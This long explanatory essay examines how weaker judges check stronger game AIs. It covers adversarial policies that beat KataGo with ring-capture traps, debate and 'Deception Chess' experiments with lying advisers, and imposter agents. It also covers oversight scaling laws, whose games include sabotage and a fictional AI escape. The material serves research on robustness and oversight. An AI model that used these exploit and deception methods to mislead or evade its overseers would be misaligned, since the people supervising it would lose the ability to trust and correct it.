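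Stockfish and Leela share data, but their networks and searches still differ. Their results can be far apart, as the queen sacrifice shows, so their disagreements are useful. By contrast, three relatives of Stockfish that all give +3 provide little more evidence than one of them would.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues deliberately created differences by training one network to play as ten players, using a label to select the player. Nine received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the others, while the tenth was trained only to win. Together they played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

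The researchers gave the team five sets of puzzles, with 100 million search visits per position. They chose among the ten answers using each player's evaluation of its own position. From the players whose evaluations were close to the highest, they selected the one with the lowest evaluation, to guard against overconfidence. The last column of the table counts a puzzle as solved if any player solved it.

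| Puzzle set | Single AlphaZero | Team's main player | Team with selection rule | At least one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Penrose | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The team solved more puzzles than the single AlphaZero in every set, though only slightly more in the first. On the Hard Talkchess set, it cut failures by about a third. Some of the benefit could have come from having ten attempts, so the researchers also let the best player try repeatedly with different random choices. On the Lichess puzzles, varied teams did better than one player given the same number of attempts.

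But a correct answer is useful only if someone can pick it out. In 11% of the Challenge puzzles and nearly 7% of the Hard Talkchess puzzles, at least one player had the solution but the rule selected another player. Zahavy and colleagues write that it is "not always easy to tell which player found the correct solution". The rule uses only the players' own evaluations, and a player that misjudges a position can still give a very confident evaluation.

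Stockfish 15 scored higher than the team with its selection rule on all five sets. The comparison favours Stockfish on the Strategic Test Suite and the Lichess puzzles, because their creators had used Stockfish to check the solutions.

### What skilled people still add

Correspondence players can spend days on the kind of analysis Martan did in minutes. They may consult several engines, decide which lines deserve more time and use what they find to reassess earlier positions. Steingrimsson's results suggest that guiding an engine this way can improve its analysis.

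Human input to engine analysis has little visible effect on the results of top correspondence tournaments. In the world championship final that ended in 2025, every decisive game resulted from a player's death. The finalists may all have added something useful, with their contributions cancelling out, or the engines may have played just as well without them. A match between the finalists and the same engines running alone would be a better test.

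Most players now seem to question engines less. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) argues that when Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, players preparing for tournaments could accept its recommended move as best and concentrate on understanding why. The study had no direct record of how players used engines. Its description fits ordinary preparation better than it fits a fortress, because in ordinary preparation the recommended move is nearly always good enough.

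### Ending games early

Engine tournaments need a rule for deciding when a position is settled, or hopeless games would run for hours. TCEC's rules from around its 14th season, in 2018 and 2019, let the organisers declare a draw from move 35 if both engines' evaluations had stayed between −0.08 and +0.08 for five moves. A capture or pawn move restarted the count. White won if both engines put White at least 10 pawns ahead for five moves in a row, and the same rule applied to Black. The system also used a tablebase to end games automatically when six or fewer pieces remained.

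By 2021 TCEC had widened the evaluation range for declaring draws to 0.15 pawns on either side of zero, according to rules quoted in the forum thread *So I got a bit of a free time and browsed latest* (2021). The poster complained that the organisers were stopping unclear games. On Stockfish's current scale, +0.15 is a winning chance of about 1.4%, so stopping these games should change few results if the evaluations are right. If both engines' evaluations are wrong in the same way, the game stops before anyone can find out.

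A disagreement between two engines can prolong a game. In the thread *Latest TCEC has 379 moves draw* (2023), Andreas Matthies, who wrote the engine RubiChess, guesses that very long games usually happen because one engine's evaluation shows an advantage that isn't there. These games take up time, but they also test whether that engine can win from the position.

Even a tablebase can produce the wrong result if it doesn't follow the same rules as the game. Posts in *Cursed win at TCEC* describe two games that the system scored as wins because its tablebase ignored the 50-move rule. The engines were playing under that rule, and their own tablebases took it into account, so the games should have been draws. In correspondence chess, according to another of the posts, the federation deliberately awards a win for such a position even if checkmate would take more than 50 moves.

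## Beating superhuman Go programs with adversarial play

Matches between strong engines are unlikely to reveal a flaw that rarely comes up in ordinary games, but an opponent trained to exploit the flaw can. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo. It won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play far better than any human, but it lost to a novice.

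Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is usually alive, meaning it can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both points and can't legally fill either one first. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

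### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play a fixed copy of KataGo, and trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no searching. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers had it play a stronger version or let KataGo search more, eventually up to 131,072 visits per move.

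The researchers also changed how the adversary searched. Programs like AlphaZero search as if the opponent chose moves the way they do. The adversary instead ran KataGo's network on each position where it was KataGo's turn, and picked the reply according to the network's move probabilities. The researchers needed to be able to run the network on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but they didn't need to see its weights.

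Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo's own training. The same group later revised this figure to 10%. The adversary played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### The circular group

The adversary plays badly from the start. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary then left a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones around it joined up into a ring. The adversary surrounded the ring over more than 100 moves. KataGo could have saved its stones with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it didn't, and the adversary captured the entire ring.

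KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network computes a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring-shaped group, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but the ring shape clearly matters. When Wang and colleagues broke rings by changing one or two stones, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the best move and the player who was winning stayed the same.

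### Other programs and a human attacker

The same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, and even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did much better. He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a customised KataGo. In the game he lost, he also captured a ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would make a top human player practically unbeatable. Pelrine could exploit the weakness without access to his opponent's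 network, though he didn't discover it himself.

Tony Wang, the novice on the team, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It therefore wasn't a better Go player than KataGo in the ordinary sense.

### The scoring objection

The team's first attack, from 2022, worked differently. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the computer's rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. This drew the reasonable objection that human players would normally have agreed those stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won.

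Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that they had turned off the optional features that make it pass more like a human. This answers the criticism that they tested it under the wrong rules. KataGo made a mistake, because it could have played on and won. But the mistake is weak evidence about its ability to judge a fight between groups. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched 32 or more positions per move.

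The objection doesn't apply to the ring attack. Wang and colleagues first stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained the second adversary against this protected version, and it won 95.7% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won by capturing stones, which counts under any normal Go rules.

### Whether more search closes the gap

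KataGo defends better when it searches more. The adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits.

The researchers also looked at ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the later adversary had trained against deeper searches, and its traps took longer to play out. In five positions from the later adversary's games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

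Extra search therefore helps most against an adversary that hasn't trained against it. Enough search would presumably solve the problem, but it would be too slow to use in a game.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of protecting a Go program. KataGo's developers had already begun using the first in December 2022. Wu chose positions with rings by hand, and the developers started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it could win again.

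For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the current adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had met. The training also lowered its ordinary playing strength by about 107 rating points at 4,096 visits.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that such a network might struggle with a ring too large for its local view. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once.

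All three failed against new adversaries. The table uses figures from the paper's longer version, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The compute column compares the total compute used to train the adversary with that used to train the network it attacked, and the last three columns show the adversary's win rate at different amounts of search by the defender.

| Defended network | New attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
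|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, continuing the nine rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

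In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack succeeds far less often when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 positions, and Pelrine could reproduce it only against a version that didn't search.

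KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to its training in early 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to turn an older adversary into the "larger ring" attack. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with this approach on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

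The transformer network was weaker than KataGo and had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attack on it started from the original adversary, which had trained for 2,223 GPU-days, and added 409 more, equal to 73% of the network's own training. This is poor evidence that attacks need little compute, but it makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause of the flaw. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. In one position on a smaller board, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%, although Black was winning. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

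Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how rings work. Self-play would also explain why so many programs share the flaw, but a general weakness of neural networks could explain that too.

Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attackers, so learning to stop a known attack took relatively little compute. But each defence covered little beyond the attacks used to train it. To a person, the ring attacks are all the same trick, and someone who knows how to stop one can stop the others.

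### Go programs since 2024

In 2024, Wu and colleagues combined a convolutional network with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site announced a large new network in April 2026, and version 1.16.5, released in May, added experimental support for training transformers, according to its release notes. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show whether the ring flaw is gone. No one seems to have published a new attack, or a failed attempt at one, against the 2026 networks. KataGo's developers may have fixed the flaw, but two earlier rounds of training on ring positions looked successful until someone trained a new adversary.

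### Whether KataGo is superhuman

After Pelrine's wins, a post on the forum LessWrong was titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". The truth of that claim depends on whether "superhuman" describes a program's usual play or its worst play.

In normal play, KataGo is clearly superhuman. In the longer version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network rates about 5,120 with 4,096 visits, on a scale where the best human had reached 3,877. In 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo won a match against KataGo 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start in each game.

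For worst-case play, the same paper proposes a stricter standard called "human-robust". It involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand any of the program's decisions to a competent person, without telling that person what is about to go wrong. The program fails if the person would reliably do much better. KataGo fails even if the person is an amateur, who would capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary closed the trap.

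No single rating can describe these results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would place it about 620 points above KataGo, at roughly 5,740, but its results against people are those of a beginner. It is more accurate to call KataGo superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, and to report its results against other opponents separately.

### Blocked positions in chess

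Chess players once used anti-computer strategies too. In 2003 Garry Kasparov beat the program X3D Fritz in one game of a drawn match by keeping the position blocked. Fritz shuffled its pieces back and forth while he slowly prepared an attack. In a 2008 blitz game, Hikaru Nakamura locked the position against Rybka and waited. Rybka was ahead in material, so it sacrificed some to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, and then lost.

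These methods exploited engines that couldn't look far enough ahead to make a long-term plan. They also required a very strong player, whereas the Go adversary loses to novices. Today's engines still misjudge some blocked positions, as Stockfish did against Leela in April 2025, but holding a fortress usually gets the weaker side only a draw.

Nobody has established a comparable attack on current chess engines. Wang and colleagues tested only Go, and they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. No one seems to have published an equally large training run against Stockfish, so we don't know whether Stockfish would fail.

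Chess may be harder to attack than Go. A Go adversary can give up most of the board and still win everything back with one huge capture, but a chess player who makes equally bad moves will probably be checkmated before any trap can work. Stockfish also examines far more positions than KataGo, so it should detect most traps in time. Board size may also matter, because the original Go adversary succeeded with rings only on boards of at least 12×12. However, Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Leela's evaluations, which show that strong chess engines also have blind spots. To exploit one, an attacker would still have to steer a real game into it and win from there.

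### Average strength and worst-case errors

Suppose a flaw turns one win into a loss in every 10,000 ordinary games a Go program plays. Its average score falls by 0.0001, or about 0.07 rating points. Testers would need about 96 million games to measure a difference that small, roughly as many as KataGo has played in its entire public training run. Self-play training is also unlikely to correct the flaw, because it almost never affects the result. But an adversary can make the rare position that exposes the flaw appear in nearly every game, and the program then loses most of them.

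A high rating therefore doesn't limit how badly a program can play in positions it rarely encounters. Making the program stronger on average doesn't necessarily help. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer, it became a better player but also more vulnerable to the original adversary.

A much weaker player can find these errors, but the adversary had no real handicap apart from its weakness at Go. It could query KataGo's network without limit, play a million games against an opponent that never changed, and determine the winner of each game from the rules. An attacker without those advantages would have a harder time finding flaws, although Pelrine's wins show that once someone has found one, others can exploit it with very few resources.

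Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. If the researchers had run out of money shortly before that, they might have concluded that KataGo was safe.

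## Weaker judges advised by stronger players

A judge can use most of the checks so far to find out whether an engine has made a mistake. Sometimes a judge must instead act on a stronger player's advice without being able to verify it, and perhaps without knowing whether the adviser is honest. Researchers and amateurs have used chess to test whether a weaker party can choose between stronger advisers, train a stronger system or learn from one.

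### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Their model for this is a game of Go. A novice who can't judge a move that AlphaZero recommends can have two copies of the program play on from it and then count the score. The judge has to follow only one line of play, as when two chess engines play out a position they evaluate differently.

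Irving and colleagues also give an example in words. One debater recommends Alaska for a holiday, and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears about beaches or temperatures only if the dispute depends on them. If the first debater switches to Hawaii, the second wins, because by switching the first has conceded that Bali was better than Alaska.

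In theory, a judge can settle very hard questions this way. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. The debater must then say how many there are in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one is false, and the opponent points it out. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

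Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after one debater has said x and the other has replied y. The first debater can force a win if there is an x for which H favours them whatever y is. With more turns, the condition becomes "there is a statement such that for every reply there is a statement...", which has the same form as the claim that White can force checkmate. Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

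Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the original theory could require an honest debater to do a calculation too long to carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest one does vastly more.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. Go is an easy setting because the rules determine the winner, so a debater gains nothing by sounding convincing. If the judge has to decide after a few moves and some explanation, a debater can win with a false explanation.

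### Deception Chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, suggested a chess experiment to find out whether people can use expert advice when most of the experts are lying. A weaker player faces an opponent while advised by three stronger players. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. *Deception Chess*, a post by the organiser Zane (2023) on the forum LessWrong, describes the first game.

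The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a Chess.com program that Zane estimated was rated 1200 to 1300. Alex discussed the moves with the advisers in a group chat for about two and a half hours and won the game. Afterwards, though, Alex gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

On move 21, the honest adviser wanted to move the queen to d5. The liar whom Alex trusted also thought this was the best move, so they made up a warning that the queen might get trapped there. Alex chose a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar had accidentally saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. The liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted them and then cause a disaster, but the program played so badly that the game was decided before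 they could do this.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisers. If all three advisers agreed on a move, Alex took that as a strong sign that it was good, and otherwise avoided anything that looked risky. This worked against a weak opponent, but it also made Alex reject a pawn advance on move 30 because it looked like a sacrifice, even though the honest adviser believed it would lead to a simple win. A judge who follows this policy will turn down moves like AlphaGo's 37th, where a stronger adviser can help most.

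The second player, Max, lost his game but identified both liars afterwards, unlike Alex, who had misidentified the honest adviser and won. Max was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22, one of the liars told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and Max captured at once. He was checkmated 12 moves later. After the game, he said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, and when he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

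The project ended after these two games. One win in two is compatible with a true winning rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The project also had no games with three honest advisers for comparison, and Max might have lost even with those, because he misread the notation and played moves that nobody had recommended. If players won 50% of games with honest advisers and 25% when two of the three lied, an organiser would need about 58 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. At two and a half hours each, those games would take 290 hours, with four people taking part throughout.

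### Written debates and voting agents

A related post from November 2023, *AI debate*, avoided the long games by asking readers to judge single positions. Its author wrote the arguments for both an honest and a dishonest "AI". In the first position, at least three readers, one of them rated 2100, chose the dishonest side's move. This is weak evidence of successful deception, because the two moves were almost equally good. The readers' comments are more informative. One reader, rated about 1450, wrote that once a line ran three or more moves, they could no longer rule out hidden traps and had to go with whichever side was more persuasive.

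The moves in the second position differed much more in strength. By the engine's evaluation, the honest side's pawn move left White about two pawns ahead, and the liar's move left White about two pawns behind. Readers could question both sides. One reader asked several careful questions, became 75% confident in the liar and played the losing move. The liar had dismissed Black's strongest reply, a pawn capture, by giving a line in which White won material. The reader never asked the honest side about this line, and later wrote that even after six moves by each side it wasn't clear why Black was winning.

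The post's rules let each side answer the reader's questions but not respond to the other side's statements. In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the honest side would have attacked the false line directly. The reader's mistake is therefore evidence against cross-examining advisers separately, but provides little evidence about debate. Outside chess, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak judges did much worse with a single adviser arguing for a wrong answer than with a debate.

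Language models can play such games in place of people, which saves people's time. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed and voted on their moves against Stockfish, set to a rating of 2200. In some games one agent was an imposter who argued for a weak move, and in some the agents were warned that there might be an imposter. The table gives the median final evaluation for the agents' side, in centipawns, over 20 games of each kind.

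| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| One imposter | −116 | +72 |

The warning helped by 188 centipawns when there was an imposter and hurt by about 152 when there wasn't. If we treat these medians as averages, the warning helps overall only when an imposter is present in more than about 45% of games. As with cheating accusations, the value of suspicion depends on the base rate. Twenty games are too few to put much weight on the 45% figure. The agents were also judging their peers, so the experiment doesn't show how a much weaker judge would do.

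### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A weak judge may also have to train a stronger system by marking its answers or supplying examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI imitated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. One task was to find the first move in chess puzzles from Lichess.

They first trained a small model on puzzles with the correct solutions. This weak supervisor then answered new puzzles, and they trained a larger model on its answers, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct solutions, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

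PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct solutions − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student 36%, and the copy trained on correct solutions 60%, the PGR is (36 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.4. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

A student can do better than its supervisor because it learned something about chess from its earlier training on text. The supervisor's answers may mainly identify the task, which the student can then do using what it learned earlier. But if the student learns to predict the supervisor too well, it will copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of them, in chess as in the other tasks.

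The PGR on chess puzzles could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, it also fell as the student grew, whereas larger students recovered more of the gap on yes-or-no language tasks. One possible reason is that even a poor supervisor is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, while most of its answers to a chess puzzle may be wrong.

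Burns and colleagues got better results by using smaller steps. The weak model supervised a slightly larger model, which supervised a second, larger one, which then supervised the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept increasing with the student's size instead of levelling off as before. The method helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

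A judge of a superhuman system couldn't calculate the PGR, because it requires correct solutions. Burns and colleagues had correct solutions and checked their results against them many times while developing their methods. Their students had also learned from text written by people, some of whom presumably played chess much better than the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that such knowledge may be easier to bring out than knowledge that no human has written down.

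### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can also try to make a weak judge stronger. One obstacle is that a network may not use human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper ones.

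Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore looked for concepts without using human labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same position. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same point in the worse one. A concept is then a list of weights v, as many of them zero as possible, for which

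v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. It stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the rejected plan doesn't. (For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.)

Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and trained it on positions that illustrated one concept. They kept the concept if this training improved its performance on new positions of the same kind more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because the network's activity in human games could account for them about as well as its activity in AlphaZero's games.

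Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
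| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives +6 for the fourth player, but the counts give +9. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles must give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice what chance variation would typically produce, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

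In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

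The article describes no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. They could have tested it by showing some players solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, much as they did with the weaker version of the program.

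A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The lessons may therefore have taught the grandmasters to agree with AlphaZero, which would make them worse at noticing when it is wrong. A follow-up could include positions where a much longer search has shown AlphaZero's move to be a mistake, and compare how often the grandmasters reject that move before and after the lessons.

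## Applying the methods to AI systems outside games

Chess and Go give the judge several advantages. The rules decide who won, and an engine that has lost can't change the score. Testers can easily play another 100,000 games. Regan could calibrate his model on ten years of games that were presumably almost all played honestly, and the programmers who build tablebases can work out the correct result of an endgame without relying on an engine. Stockfish also plays the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

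People also want AI systems to forecast elections, write software and judge research plans, but these tasks usually lack at least one of those advantages. Researchers have nevertheless tried applying most of the methods from games to language models.

### Scoring models on tests of unequal difficulty

Regan's model allows for how hard each position was. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does the same for exams by estimating people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to AI models and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They predict a model's score as

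score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. This has the same form as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so two models may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through other models and benchmarks that link them. The fit rated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

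If the benchmark's difficulty were 3.5, GPT-5 would score 3% and GPT-4 almost 0%. Scores near zero give little information about a benchmark's difficulty, because any sufficiently high difficulty would produce them. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

They also admit that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Elo ratings have the same limitation for chess engines whose styles suit some opponents and not others.

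The bigger limitation is that somebody has to know the right answers. Regan could grade human players because he had an engine stronger than any of them, but a benchmark only works on questions that somebody can mark.

### Votes in place of results

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models without an answer key. A visitor types a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. But a vote only records which reply the visitor preferred, so a confident wrong answer can win.

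Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, gathered data on two million of these battles, covering 243 models. Each model averaged about 16,000 battles, enough for a margin of error of about five rating points if the battles were spread evenly. A shortage of votes therefore did not cause the main problems.

The site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Someone accusing a chess player of cheating would inflate the match rate in the same way by trying several engines and reporting only the highest result.

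Companies whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared about 30%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. If we treat those win rates as scores against one opponent, the gain is about 200 Elo points. Much of that gain may not carry over to other uses.

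The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired. Because the prompts change over time, ratings from different periods are comparable only if enough models from both periods continue to be matched against each other.

Some of the researchers who wrote the paper work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating it after one of these models seemed to get too few battles. That is reason to read their criticism with some care, but the counts of hidden tests and removed models don't depend on their motives. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

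### Rating the overseer and the overseen

A model that is good at hiding something may be bad at noticing what others hide. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each model two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as a system trying to get past an overseer. It compares both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, despite that leaderboard's faults.

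The table shows how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from the ratings.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
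| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so a longer chain isn't always better. In an evenly balanced game, an overseer 400 points weaker than the system it checks succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps of 200 points, which each succeed 24% of the time and both succeed only 6% of the time. But if the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, two steps succeed 58% of the time, and three succeed 56% of the time.

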